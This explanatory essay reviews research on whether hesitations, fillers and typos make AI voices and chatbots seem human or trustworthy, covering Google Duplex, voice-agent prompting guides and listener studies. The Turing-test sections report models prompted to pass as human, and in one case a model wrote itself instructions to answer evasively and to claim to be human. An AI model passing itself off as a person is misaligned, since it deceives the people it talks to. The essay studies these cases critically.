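# Whether Hesitations and Small Errors Make AI Seem More Human or More Trustworthy

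## What hesitations, self-repairs and typos are, and how machines come to produce them

A disfluency is a break in the flow of speech, such as saying "um", stopping halfway through a word, repeating oneself or beginning a sentence again. *Fillers in Spoken Language Understanding* (Dinkar, Clavel and Vasilescu, 2023), a survey of research on "uh" and "um", cites a 1994 estimate that disfluencies make up roughly 5 to 10 per cent of natural conversation. Some voice and chat systems now produce disfluencies and typing errors too, either because a developer asked for them or because the system learned from recordings of people. A person who encounters them may mistake the machine for a human, or may only find it more humanlike. They may also affect how much she relies on the machine and whether she thinks it sincere.

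Hesitations in machine speech became a public issue in May 2018 with Google Duplex, a system that phones businesses to make bookings. At Google's developer conference, the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played recordings of Duplex calling a hair salon and a restaurant. In the salon call, the voice said "um, I'm looking for something on May third?" and later, as Quartz reported, asked for a time between "10am and, uh, 12pm". The people who answered apparently did not know they were talking to a machine. Fortune (2018) quoted the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who accused Google of "adding 'ummm' and 'aaah' to deceive the human on the other end". Within days, Google said it was designing the feature "with disclosure built-in", meaning that the system would tell people they were dealing with an AI.

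By late June, Google had added a disclosure to Duplex but kept the "um". *Google prepping its Duplex bot for a summer rollout* (Nakashima, 2018) describes a test in which an Associated Press reporter played a restaurant employee. Duplex introduced itself as "Google's automated booking service", announced that it would record the call, and then immediately asked, "Um, can I book a table for Saturday, the 30th?"

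In November, reporters thought they had caught Google breaking its promise. VentureBeat recorded a call to a San Francisco café in which the voice said only that it was calling from Google for a client. The Verge complained that Duplex never identified itself as an AI, and BGR's *Google Duplex Phone Calls Aren't Doing A Good Job* repeated the complaint. A correction then explained that the caller was human. Google used human operators for some calls, and said that its automated calls did announce themselves. Before the correction, the VentureBeat columnist had mistaken the person for a machine, writing that the pauses seemed a little too long and that repeated viewing had convinced him the voice did not sound human. The episode is therefore evidence about how listeners judge voices, but not that Duplex concealed what it was.

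### The cues

Most of these cues are familiar, but it is important to distinguish them by name because experimenters often test one cue and describe the result as if it applied to all of them.

| Cue | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Filled pause | The speaker makes a hesitation sound | "It opens at, um, nine." |
| Silent pause | The speaker stops without a sound | "It opens at ... nine." |
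| Repetition | The speaker says the same thing again | "I, I, I subscribed to the paper." |
| Restart | The speaker drops one sentence and begins another | "We could always... what time do you close?" |
| Self-repair | The speaker or writer corrects something already said or typed | "Archie likes, uh, loves Veronica." |
| Typo | The writer hits the wrong key and leaves it | "I need helo" |
| Corrected typo | The writer fixes the error in view of the reader | "I need helo", then "*help" |

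A self-repair consists of an error (the reparandum), an optional editing word (the interregnum) and a correction (the repair). In the sentence about Archie, which Dinkar and colleagues use to explain this standard scheme, these are "likes", "uh" and "loves". A program that books tickets must discard both "to Berlin" and "uh I mean" from "A train ticket to Berlin uh I mean to Paris" to get the destination right, and a good deal of engineering has gone into this kind of removal. The scheme also covers repetitions, where the correction is identical to the error, and restarts, where the speaker abandons the first part altogether. In a corrected typo, the asterisk takes the place of the editing word.

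*Google Duplex*, the post in which Google's engineers announced the system (Leviathan and Matias, 2018), gives an example of how people talk on the phone: "Friday, Saturday, Sunday we... or Friday, Saturday we're open 11 to 9". The speaker included Sunday by mistake, then removed it because it had different hours. Much of what developers now add to synthetic speech is just an editing word, like the "or" here, with no mistake to correct.

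Backchannels are one of several things that resemble disfluencies but are not speech errors or hesitations. A backchannel is a short sign of listening, such as "mhmm" or "yeah", that one person gives while the other has the floor. Timo Baumann, a speech researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, made this distinction in a Scientific American interview, *So, Umm, Google Duplex's Chatter Is Not Quite Human*, and said that Duplex had filler sounds but no backchannels. Quartz reported an "Mm-hmm" in the salon call and described it as filling an empty space. Both may have been right, since the same sound can acknowledge what someone is saying or just fill a pause.

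A hedge such as "I think" weakens a claim, even in fluent speech or in print. People often combine it with a hesitation. Dinkar and colleagues suggest that a system asked a safety-critical question might begin "uh.. I'm not an expert here but...", where only the "uh" is a disfluency. If an experiment compared this opening with a flat assertion, the experiment could not separate the effect of the "uh" from that of the hedge.

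Self-correction for effect is also common in chatbot prose, as in "This isn't a setback. It's a beginning." It looks like a self-repair, with an apparent error and a replacement, but nobody made the error, and the first half is there only so that the second can contradict it.

### Why people hesitate

On one account, speakers hesitate because planning a sentence takes effort. When the next word does not come in time, they slow, stall or say "uh". This fits well with the finding that disfluencies are more frequent in longer utterances and tend to come at the start of an utterance, when most of the planning is still to do. Language Log's *World disfluencies*, a linguist's blog post prompted by Duplex, describes a 1991 study in which Stanley Schachter and colleagues observed lecturers in ten academic disciplines. Humanities lecturers used the most filled pauses and natural scientists the fewest.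 Schachter proposed that humanities lecturers have to choose among more ways of saying the next thing. The difference disappeared when the same lecturers all spoke on a common subject, which suggests that it came from the material rather than from the sort of person who goes into each field.

The other account holds that speakers hesitate for their listeners' benefit. Herbert Clark and Jean Fox Tree gave its best-known version in 2002. In the passage that Language Log reproduces, they list three views of "uh" and "um": symptoms of a problem in speaking, non-linguistic signals for dealing with the problem, or English words that do the same job. They argue that these are words, and so prefer the term "filler" to "filled pause", which suggests a silence with noise added.

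Dinkar and colleagues find the evidence mixed and think that speakers sometimes choose an "um" for the listener and sometimes let one slip out, depending on the context. The dispute is hard to settle from recordings because the two kinds of "um" may sound the same.

Listeners draw conclusions in either case. In an example from Susan Brennan and Maurice Williams, one person asks to borrow a book and the other answers "um ... all right". The answer is yes, but the borrower may well wonder about it. Dale Barr and Mandana Seyfeddinipur found that listeners expected the speaker to mention something new after an "um", but not after a cough or sniffle of the same length. Scott Fraundorf and Duane Watson compared speech containing fillers with speech containing spliced-in coughs of equal length. Fillers helped people remember what they heard, while coughs interfered, so the extra time alone cannot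 explain the benefit. The fillers helped even when they came where speakers do not typically hesitate. An "um" can evidently affect listeners even when it doesn't come from a real difficulty at that point in the sentence, which gives developers a reason to imitate it.

### How a machine comes to hesitate

A simulated cue is a disfluency or error from a machine that does not have the difficulty the cue signals in people. The simplest way to produce one is to write it into the script or the prompt. The prompt has to be insistent, because language models learn mostly from written text and further training pushes them towards clean, grammatical prose. *Prompting voice agents to sound more realistic*, a guide from LiveKit, which supplies tools for building voice agents, recommends giving the model pairs of sentences, a "bad version" in fluent English and a better one full of "um" and "so". Timing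 matters as much as the sound, because an agent that says "um" and carries on at full speed comes across as fake. LiveKit therefore has the model write a 300-millisecond pause mark after every "um" and resume with "so". The speech engine treats the mark as an instruction to stay silent for that long.

Chaudhury, Godbole and colleagues (2024), in *Humane Speech Synthesis through Zero-Shot Emotion and Disfluency Generation*, built a research system on the same principle. They wanted a simulated patient, a pastor with a substance abuse disorder, for nursing students to practise on. One prompt told GPT-4 to play the pastor but gave no special instructions about speech. A second asked for some emotion, filler words and repeated words "to simulate stuttering", and a third asked for extreme amounts of emotion. A set of rules then turned the written cues into audio. A stutter on a short word, such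 as "m-my", became "my my". For a longer word, such as "recently", the program either repeated part of it or said the whole word twice with an "um" in between. It chose between the two at random, whereas people's stumbles have causes, even when nobody can say what they are.

A system can also learn to hesitate from recordings of people. Fillers follow patterns it could learn, since Dinkar and colleagues report that leaving them in a transcript makes the surrounding words easier for a language model to predict. Baumann, inferring as an outsider, thought Duplex might have learned from data to put an "umm" just before information that the listener should catch, though he doubted that it used fillers strategically. Google did train Duplex on anonymised phone conversations, but Leviathan and Matias write that the "hmm"s and "uh"s are added at particular points when the audio is generated, and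 do not say that Duplex learned where to place them.

By their account, an "uh" from Duplex could have several causes. Part of Duplex's voice came from an engine that stitches together units of recorded sound. Where two neighbouring units differed widely, the system added a disfluency, which presumably helped to hide the join. It also added disfluencies where it inserted an artificial wait, to signal that it was still processing. The engineers sometimes made Duplex slower than it had to be, because an instant reply to a complicated sentence felt unnatural. But a person who says "hello?" expects an answer at once, so in extreme cases Duplex bypassed its main network, relied on a quicker approximation, and usually gave a more hesitant reply. In that case the hesitation reflected a poorer guess, but a listener could not have told it apart from an "uh" added at a join in the audio.

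The third route is covering a delay, which overlaps with the other two because someone still has to write the covering phrase or train a model to produce it. In an example from VentureBeat, a restaurant employee responds uncertainly to a request for a table for three, and Duplex repeats "ah, for three", which gains it a moment. Delays have persisted as models have improved, because a model that reasons or looks something up before answering leaves a silence that the caller may take for a dropped line.

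### What developers do now

OpenAI now deals with the silence by splitting the work between two models. *Introducing GPT‑Live* (OpenAI, 2026) announced, on 8 July, a voice model for ChatGPT that is full-duplex, meaning that it can listen and speak at the same time. Earlier voice systems waited for the user to stop speaking. GPT-Live decides many times a second whether to talk, keep listening, pause or interrupt, and it passes harder questions to a slower model while it carries on the conversation. Uberti and Malkani (2026) acknowledge in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that talking cannot hide an arbitrarily slow response.

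The "mhmm" and "yeah" that OpenAI advertised are backchannels. They show attention and don't imply trouble speaking, so findings about "um" do not automatically apply to them. Developers can set how often they occur with instructions in plain English. The settings in OpenAI's *Prompting GPT-Live* run from none to "very frequent", and the sample prompt for an encouraging fitness coach aims for eight to twelve small reactions in half a minute. A sample persona for brainstorming at a whiteboard also includes true hesitation, in the form of "little thinking pauses" that are part of the character and need not coincide with any computation. OpenAI opened the model to outside developers in September, for telephone calls among other uses (*Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, 2026). Anyone studying backchannels from these conversations will need the audio, because a brief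 "mm hmm" may not get its own message in the transcript.

OpenAI tells developers using gpt-realtime-2, a voice model that reasons before it speaks, to avoid "Hmm..." and "Let me think..." because, in its view, filler makes the wait feel longer. It advises having the model name the action instead, as in "I'll check that order now." OpenAI's guidance for the older gpt-realtime-1.5 still approves "One moment." and "Let me see." LiveKit, by contrast, recommends beginning a lookup with "Hmm, let me just check that", followed by half a second of silence.

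LiveKit wants the agent to sound like a real person on a call, while OpenAI, at least in this guide, wants the caller to know that work is under way. Neither company presents listener data showing which approach serves callers better. One advantage of an action phrase such as "I'll check that order now" is that someone can verify it, whereas "Hmm" hints at a state of mind without asserting anything. Even so, OpenAI cautions developers that when GPT-Live says "I'm checking that", this does not confirm that the work has begun.

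### Four effects on the listener

Developers tend to say that disfluencies make a system sound natural, and Google had some evidence for this. Leviathan and Matias wrote that in user studies conversations with disfluencies sounded more familiar and natural. Scott Huffman, vice president of engineering for the Google Assistant, told reporters that people used to hang up on an early, stilted prototype. He said the success rate rose with each step towards a more natural sound, and according to VentureBeat he singled out the disfluencies as the key. But Google was improving the whole system over the same period, and people may stay on the line for several reasons, such as thinking that a person is calling, or knowing it is a machine and finding it bearable.

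Those reasons correspond to different outcomes, which researchers have to measure separately. An identity judgment is a person's decision about whether the other party is a human or a machine. Perceived humanlikeness is how human something seems, and it can be high even when the listener knows that it is a machine. It often accompanies mind attribution, which is crediting the thing with thought, intention or feeling. Competence trust is the willingness to rely on a speaker who seems able and well informed. Perceived sincerity is the impression that a speaker means what they say.

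Suppose a woman rings her pharmacy and a voice tells her that it is an automated assistant. She asks whether she can take her new tablets with the old ones. "Um... yes," it says, "you can." The "um" doesn't change her identity judgment, since she still has no doubt that the voice is a machine. But it makes the voice seem more humanlike, as if it were thinking the question over, and more sincere than the smooth recording she used to get. It also lowers her competence trust. She is less confident in the answer and decides to ask the pharmacist.

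Another caller might react differently. A caller who trusts an answer less after hearing "um" is right to do so only if the assistant is wrong more often when it says "um", which she cannot tell by listening. In that case her trust is calibrated, because it falls where the system is less reliable. If a developer's prompt added the "um"s only for realism, she has doubted a sound answer for no reason, and next time she may accept a bad one because it was fluent.

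## Whether the cues make people think a machine is a person

The pharmacy's voice told its caller that it was automated. Some laws require such a notice, but many callers don't get one and have to judge from the sound alone whether they are talking to a person. When researchers ask how they decide, people often mention hesitations and slips as signs of a person. It is less clear whether an added "um" changes the decision, because few researchers have played listeners the same machine voice with and without it.

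### The same "um" from people and machines

In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 22 Americans the first 10 to 15 seconds of 16 simulated scam calls. Two American men recorded half of the clips, and two synthetic voices supplied the other half. Both halves used the same four scripts, each read once calmly and once urgently. For every clip, the listeners answered "AI", "human" or "unsure", rated their confidence and explained their choice.

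The 22 listeners got 132 of 352 answers right, or 37.5 per cent. The most common answer was "human" for six of the eight synthetic clips and "AI" for five of the eight human ones. Bhatti and colleagues call these majorities, although in two cases the leading answer had only 10 of the 22 votes. Even so, 47 per cent of the listeners chose "very confident" for at least five clips. Those who had taken part in cybersecurity awareness programmes got 6.4 clips right on average, compared with 6.0 for the whole group.

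In their explanations, listeners treated fillers, pauses, repetitions and breathing as signs of a person. One wrote, "You can hear the person pausing and using 'umm' or 'hmm'." Another noticed that a speaker had "faltered in the speech at least once". Voices that seemed too smooth or too crisp made listeners suspicious. The researchers call this reasoning the imperfection heuristic, the belief that people stumble because they are thinking as they speak, while a machine's speech is perfect.

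But the "uh"s and "um"s were part of the scripts, so the human and synthetic versions of each clip contained the same ones. A listener who went by fillers alone would have given both versions the same answer and been right about one of them. We can learn from the experiment what people rely on, or at least what they say they rely on, but not whether the fillers made anyone more likely to answer "human", since there were no clips without them for comparison.

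Something else must have separated the two versions, possibly the particular voices. One synthetic voice, Michael, read two of the scripts, and "human" was the most common answer for all four of its clips. One of the men read the same two scripts, and "human" tied for the most common answer once but never led. Much of the apparent reversal could come from one convincing synthetic voice and one unconvincing human reader.

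### Worse than chance, or guessing

Bhatti and colleagues report that discriminability was close to zero, meaning that listeners could hardly tell people and machines apart. Yet the listeners' score of 37.5 per cent looks worse than guessing. To do reliably worse than guessing, they would have to hear some difference between people and machines and then mislabel which was which.

Discriminability comes from signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell two things apart from a general leaning towards one answer. Here a hit is calling a synthetic clip "AI", and a false alarm is calling a human clip "AI". The measure is

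d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. A suspicious listener who answers "AI" to 60 per cent of the synthetic clips and 60 per cent of the human ones has a d′ of zero. She catches most of the machines, but only because she says "AI" so often.

The two results conflict mostly because the researchers scored "unsure" answers as wrong. Someone who cannot tell the voices apart, answers "unsure" a quarter of the time and guesses otherwise will score 37.5 per cent on average. The actual share of "unsure" answers was probably a little smaller. The clip-by-clip results contain 132 correct answers and at least 147 definite errors, which leaves at most 73 "unsure" answers, or 21 per cent. When listeners gave a definite answer, they were right between 42 and 47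 per cent of the time. The higher figure is consistent with guessing, while the lower one suggests a mild tendency to choose the wrong answer.

The researchers compared 37.5 per cent with 50 per cent and found the difference statistically significant. But 50 per cent was the wrong baseline because listeners could also answer "unsure". The researchers also treated 352 answers about four voices as independent. It is safer to conclude that these listeners could not tell the voices apart than that they did worse than chance.

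### Larger studies of synthetic voices

Listeners did much better in some larger studies. In *Better Be Computer or I'm Dumb*, Warren, Tucker and colleagues (2024) had more than 1,200 people judge clips from three widely used collections of real and fake audio. The listeners were right 73 per cent of the time, and identified human voices correctly more often than machine ones. The researchers also sorted more than 24,000 of the listeners' explanations into themes. Listeners relied on intuition and on features of the language, and often made mistakes because of their ideas about what machines could do. For example, many took an accent or background noise as a sign of a real person.

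In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026) asked 47 people to mark the parts of a recording that they thought were synthetic. When the whole recording was synthetic, they detected it less often than chance would predict. But they also rated how mechanical, expressive and clear each recording sounded, and those ratings differed between real and synthetic speech. They evidently heard a difference that their judgments of what was synthetic did not reflect. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* finds that unaided listeners are unreliable at detecting synthetic speech across recent studies, though it also cites research in which pauses and audible breaths were useful cues.

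Most of these recordings had one speaker. In a conversation the machine also has to respond, which gives it more ways to go wrong. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, recorded volunteers talking to nine voice systems, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for 20 to 60 seconds at a time. In an online game, 397 players heard these recordings mixed with conversations between people, and made 2,968 judgments about whether the second speaker was human. They judged real people to be human 87 per cent of the time in English and 70 per cent in Chinese, but no voice system more than 31 per cent of the time. The researchers had collected the judgments by September 2025, before full-duplex models such as GPT-Live came out, so current systems may well do better.

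Li and colleagues had people rate the conversations on 18 features to find out what made the machines recognizable. The systems did well on logic and memory but badly on rhythm and emotion. They rarely used fillers or made breath sounds, and they tended to be formal and too agreeable. Because these traits occurred together in the same systems, the lack of "um"s may have helped people identify the machines or may just have accompanied a flat delivery.

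More direct evidence on fillers comes from conversations the researchers made with two text-to-speech programs. The programs read scripts written by a language model whose instructions asked for or suggested filler words. Players took these voices for human 26 to 38 per cent of the time, more often than for most of the systems that had to hold a real conversation. The programs had other advantages, since they used copies of the volunteers' voices and the researchers added background noise. Players still were not fooled most of the time, so a few fillers in a script are not enough to make a machine pass as human.

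### Casual style in written conversation

People reading a chat can't hear a voice, so they look for signs of a person in the wording. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, asked people to judge whether a person or an AI had written short self-presentations. Readers associated first-person pronouns and words about family with human authors, but these were equally common in the AI texts. In three further experiments, the researchers used such beliefs to produce AI texts that readers perceived as "more human than human". These experiments are better evidence that cues affect judgments than listeners' explanations are, because the researchers used the cues to change readers' judgments. However, the experiments dealt with the general wording of a text, not typos or hesitations.

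The best-known recent evidence comes from the Turing test. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports 1,023 games of up to five minutes, played by students and paid online participants. In each game, an interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then had to say which was the person. If interrogators cannot tell the two apart, they should pick the machine in about half the games.

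Each of the two main models played with two prompts. The shorter one told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave it some background information. The longer one added a persona, a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. GPT-4.5 won 73 per cent of its games with the persona and 36 per cent without it. LLaMa-3.1-405B won 56 per cent with it and 38 per cent without. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, won 23 per cent. Jones and Bergen later extended the games to 15 minutes and replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn, with GPT-5. GPT-5 won 59 per cent with the same persona.

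Linguistic style was the most common kind of reason interrogators gave, at 27 per cent, and one example is "they had a typo". In *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, a UC San Diego news release about the study, Bergen says the models were winning because they made mistakes as a person would. He may be right, but the experiment did not vary the mistakes or the casual style while keeping the rest of the persona the same. The persona also changed the model's apparent age, temperament, interests and vocabulary. Jones and Bergen tried five prompts beforehand and kept the one that worked best, and they say future research should examine which features of a prompt make a model seem human.

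Jones and Bergen doubt that style alone could explain the result. A machine in this test has to seem more human than a real person talking to the same interrogator, and they argue that superficial tricks could not achieve this. They assume that being real helps the person seem human. If interrogators expect people to write casually, and the real person happens to write carefully, style alone could decide the outcome. Jones and Bergen themselves suggest that people might have matched the model if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

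In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) ran a similar test in Finnish with ChatGPT 5.2. They expected the model to fail, partly because colloquial Finnish differs a good deal from written Finnish. At the end, 17 of the 36 judges correctly identified the human, 16 chose the machine as the human, and 3 were undecided.

The judges also gave a verdict and a reason after each pair of answers, and they did worst when they relied on language. One judge asked what advice the two respondents would give their 10-year-old selves. The model's answer left out a comma and used the colloquial form "mee", roughly "gonna", and the judge took these as signs of a person. Judges mentioned colloquial language in 23 verdicts, always as a sign of a human. They were right in 2, wrong in 15 and undecided in 6.

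Segersven and Henttonen asked the model to write its own prompt for the test. It wrote instructions to use incomplete sentences, "minor hesitations" and everyday expressions, but also to forget details, answer evasively and claim to be human. Every game used this prompt, so the Finnish test cannot isolate the effect of the casual style either. Experiments with corrected typos come closer to isolating it because they vary only one kind of written cue.

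How well people can tell a machine from a person also depends on how well the machine is prompted. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on AI imitations of particular individuals, cites earlier two-party tests in which judges took GPT-4 for human in 49.7 per cent of games with its best prompt, while they took real people for human in 66 per cent. It also describes an online game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with a person or a bot. Players correctly identified their partner 68 per cent of the time overall, but only 60 per cent of the time when it was a bot.

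### Why the cue loses its value

An "um" is evidence of a person only if people say it more often than machines do. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the exact relation:

odds of a person after the "um" = odds before × (share of people who say "um" ÷ share of machines that say it)

Suppose half of all callers are people and half are machines, and 90 per cent of the people but only 10 per cent of the machines say "um" in the opening seconds of a call. Hearing an "um" multiplies the odds that the caller is a person by 9, which raises the chance from 50 to 90 per cent. If developers add fillers until 80 per cent of machines say "um", hearing one multiplies the odds by only 1.125, which raises the chance from 50 to 53 per cent. The "um" is then almost no evidence of a person, even though people talk the same way as before.

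| In the opening seconds | When 10% of machines say "um" | When 80% of machines say "um" |
|---|---|---|
| Caller says "um" | Odds × 9 (90% chance of a person) | Odds × 1.125 (53%) |
| Caller does not say "um" | Odds × 0.11 (10%) | Odds × 0.5 (33%) |

If machines say "um" more often than people do, hearing an "um" is evidence of a machine. The colloquial Finnish may be a similar case. A judge who took colloquial wording as a sign of the model would have been right in 15 of the 17 decided cases.

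Listeners may be slow to adjust because a caller who guesses wrong about whether a voice is a person seldom finds out. But a developer can change how often a machine says "um" with a few lines in a prompt.

### Fluent people taken for machines

The lower row of the table shows the opposite error. Suppose a man rings a hotel and the receptionist answers without an "um". If he still assumes that only 10 per cent of machines hesitate, he will think there is a 10 per cent chance that she is a person. With the newer machines, the chance is actually 33 per cent. Her fluency is still some evidence of a machine, and stronger evidence than an "um" now is of a person, but he gives it far too much weight. Bhatti and colleagues found listeners reasoning this way about real recordings. One rejected a human speaker because the message was "monotone and too flawless".

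People seem to be becoming more suspicious of real voices in general. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, repeated a 2021 online game in which players label short clips as real or fake. In the new version, 1,768 players made 35,532 judgments, with fakes from 138 systems. Accuracy on fake clips was almost the same as in 2021, at 71.2 per cent against 72.9, but accuracy on real clips fell from 72.7 to 64.1 per cent.

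Müller and Choong conclude that people trust real speech less, but have not become worse at hearing the flaws in synthetic speech. However, if players had only become more suspicious, they would have caught more of the fakes as well as rejecting more of the real clips, and they caught slightly fewer fakes. By the formula above, d′ fell from about 1.2 to 0.9, so players had become more suspicious and also worse at telling real clips from fakes. They may have become worse at this because the fakes were better. Players detected only 61.3 per cent of those from commercial services, for example. The newer game also used different recordings of real people, which could account for part of the change. The researchers did not measure whether the rejected speakers were especially fluent.

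Players learned the right answer after each clip, which callers rarely do. Accuracy was 67 per cent in players' first five rounds and 71 per cent among those who had played more than 15. Practice may have helped, but many people stopped playing early, and those who stayed may have been better to begin with.

Hesitating more does not always make a speaker seem human. In *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026), listeners took breathing and lip smacks as signs of a real recording, but mumbling and stumbling over words as signs of a fake. They also took accents as a sign of a fake, whereas many listeners in the study by Warren and colleagues had taken them as a sign of a human. The columnist who mistook a human caller for Google Duplex in 2018 had also taken the caller's pauses as evidence of a machine. Listeners may hear the same stumble as a person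 thinking or a program malfunctioning, depending on which mistakes they expect a machine to make.

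## Whether hesitant speech makes a known machine seem humanlike

Hesitations may affect what people think of a voice even when they know it is synthetic. Researchers measure this through naturalness, perceived humanlikeness and mind attribution, and readers can easily confuse results on these measures. Naturalness is a judgment about whether the audio sounds like real speech, without clicks, misplaced stress or flat intonation. Perceived humanlikeness and mind attribution are judgments about the speaker. A recorded station announcement can sound perfectly natural without making passengers think the loudspeaker has feelings. Audiences readily see R2-D2, the robot in *Star Wars*, as brave or impatient, even though it only beeps and whistles.

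Mind attribution has at least two dimensions. For *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007), Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner ran an online survey in which people compared pairs of characters, including a baby, a dog, God and the robot Kismet, and said which was more capable of, for example, feeling pain or making plans. The answers varied mainly along the dimensions of experience, the capacity to feel (including hunger, fear, pain and joy), and agency, the capacity to think and act (including memory, planning and self-control). Respondents gave the robot some agency but hardly any experience.

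An "um" could suggest agency or experience. If a voice assistant says "um" before naming a restaurant, a listener might think it is searching its memory, which counts as agency. If it says "um" before turning down a request, she might think it feels awkward, which counts as experience. A single rating of humanlikeness could rise in either case, so it would not show which impression she had formed. Koban and Banks, who analysed six studies of a humanoid robot (967 participants in total), also distinguish rating a robot's mental capacities from saying outright that it has a mind. Someone might agree that a robot remembers and plans but still deny that it has a mind.

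### Japanese speech with and without disfluencies

Mokhtari, Hatano and colleagues (2026), in *Which One Sounds More Human-like*, trained a speech synthesiser on 32,535 short stretches of one Japanese woman's everyday conversation. She had recorded them around 2000, wearing a headset microphone at home, at friends' houses and in her car. The team had the synthesiser say the same things with and without disfluencies, and most people found the disfluent versions more humanlike. Their earlier conference paper, *非流暢な合成音声* ("Disfluent Synthetic Speech", 2025), describes the sentences and results in detail.

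The 135 listeners, all native speakers of Japanese, knew that every voice was synthetic. They heard two versions of each of five sentences, replaying them as often as they liked, and chose the version with more *ningenmi*, roughly "human touch". On average, 68 per cent chose the disfluent version.

| Sentence, in English | What the disfluent version added | Chose the disfluent version |
|---|---|---|
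| The places I'd like to travel to are Morocco and France | Two fillers; two phrases ending in a sharp rise and fall in pitch | 64% |
| 13 plus 28 equals 41 | A stretched vowel in the middle of "forty-one" | 70% |
| So when I went to the supermarket, my teacher was there | Three phrases ending in "ne" with a sharp rise in pitch | 73% |
| In Hokuriku, hot water comes out of the roads in November | Two phrases ending in "desu ne", one with a sharp rise | 67% |
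| I first went to Sensō-ji in June 2022 | One filler; a stretched vowel in "two thousand" | 66% |

Several of these additions would not sound like hesitations to an English speaker. Japanese speakers often break a sentence into phrases and mark the end of each with a jump in pitch or a particle such as "ne", which works a little like "you know". Toshiyuki Sadanobu, one of the researchers, regards this as a kind of disfluency. The supermarket sentence, which scored highest, contained no hesitation sounds. Its three "ne"s appeal to the listener, so people may have preferred it because it was friendlier. The word *ningenmi* also suggests warmth more than "human-like" in the English title does, so the answers don't show whether people found a voice warm or humanlike.

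The stretched vowel and the sharp rise on "ne" were the only types of disfluency that appeared on their own. Majorities preferred the sentences that contained them, so neither seems to have hurt. The other types always appeared in combination, so the experiment has no separate result for "um" or its Japanese equivalents. The two sentences with fillers had the lowest scores, but with 135 listeners, each percentage has a margin of error of about 8 points, which makes the ranking unreliable. The scores also showed no clear pattern by number of disfluencies. The Morocco sentence had four and scored lowest, while the supermarket sentence had three and scored highest.

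The 68 per cent figure also doesn't measure how much more human the disfluent voice seemed. It could have been 100 per cent even if every listener had noticed only a very slight difference. Listeners notice small differences more easily when they hear the versions side by side, but a caller hears only one.

Mokhtari and colleagues report that the answers also varied with where people grew up, particularly for certain sounds. In the conference paper, only 2 of the 11 people from Aichi chose the disfluent version of the Morocco sentence, but all 11 chose the stretched "forty-one". The woman whose speech trained the system spoke the Kinki dialect, from the region around Osaka and Kyoto, and people from elsewhere may have found some of the pitch movements less familiar. But the paper gives 45 percentages from small groups, one for each of five sentences in nine prefectures, and a few would probably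 look unusual by chance.

### What makes a synthetic "um" convincing

Researchers tested fillers on known machines long before synthetic voices were this good. In *Should Agents Speak Like, um, Humans*, Pfeifer and Bickmore (2009) designed an animated character that said "um" and "uh". They found that people in conversation tended to look away from their partner while saying a filler, especially at the start of a turn, and used this to control where the character looked. Participants in a preliminary experiment had mixed attitudes to the result. According to Dinkar and colleagues, some thought the fillers made the conversation more natural, while others expected an agent to speak fluently and found them inappropriate.

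Those participants reacted to the same kind of character, so they disagreed partly because they had different ideas about how a machine should talk. Those ideas may well have changed since 2009. Someone who has spent a year talking to a chatty voice assistant may no longer expect a machine to be fluent, and may find an "um" less odd or not notice it.

The quality of the voice has changed too. In older systems that joined pieces of recorded speech, one team had to put a silence after each filler to avoid an audible join. Some later researchers found that inserting fillers directly into synthetic speech made it sound worse, and others found that even a well-placed filler had to sound right in its sentence. Székely, Henter and colleagues (2019) review this history in *How to train your fillers* and describe a system that learned fillers from about nine hours of one man's speech on a technology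 podcast. For one version, they left every "uh" and "um" out of the transcripts, but the system still learned to produce them and put fillers into 34 per cent of its utterances when given fluent text to read.

To find out whether these hesitations were believable, the researchers asked 40 native English speakers to compare pairs of synthetic sentences, each containing one filler. Listeners picked the version with the more realistic hesitation, or answered "both" or "neither". They chose "neither" only 7 per cent of the time. When the researchers specified the filler, listeners preferred "um" to "uh". Listeners found a filler in the middle of a sentence plausible more often when the system, rather than the researchers, had selected the word, but this made no difference at the beginning of a sentence.

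That experiment is good evidence that a synthetic hesitation can sound realistic. But every sentence had one, so without a fluent version for comparison, the experiment couldn't show whether hesitating made the voice seem more human. The researchers also drew listeners' attention to the hesitation and had them judge it, which is a narrower task than judging the speaker.

Székely and colleagues also found that the podcaster spoke more slowly in stretches with a filler, at 4.32 syllables a second compared with 4.55 in stretches without one, even after subtracting the time the filler took. The synthesiser reproduced this pattern, slowing from 4.89 to 4.50. LiveKit warns developers that an "um" followed by an answer at full speed sounds fake. The missing slowdown may be why, although the researchers did not test how listeners react to the mismatch.

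In a separate test, listeners rated the system's fluent sentences as more natural when its final training had used only the most fluent 44 per cent of the recordings. A developer who trains a voice on real conversation to get good "um"s may therefore end up with slightly less natural speech between them.

Some disfluencies may not make even human speech sound more natural. Dinkar and colleagues describe a 1995 study in which Jean Fox Tree digitally removed repetitions from recordings of human speech, and listeners' ratings of naturalness did not change. This is a reason to doubt that repeating words would make a machine sound more natural, though saying "um" might.

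### Less careful pronunciation

Besides hesitations, developers could copy the way people slur and shorten words, as when "going to" becomes "gonna". Linguists call this phonetic reduction. It isn't a disfluency, because the speech keeps flowing, but the argument for imitating it is much the same. In 2026 the University of Texas at El Paso publicised research by Nigel Ward in a news release, *UTEP Study Findings Could Help Make AI Voices More Natural-Sounding*. Ward argues that voice assistants sound cold because their makers aim for complete clarity, and that they should give up some precision to build trust and rapport. A bank's assistant, for example, might speak crisply during a transaction and less precisely to a customer who seems stressed.

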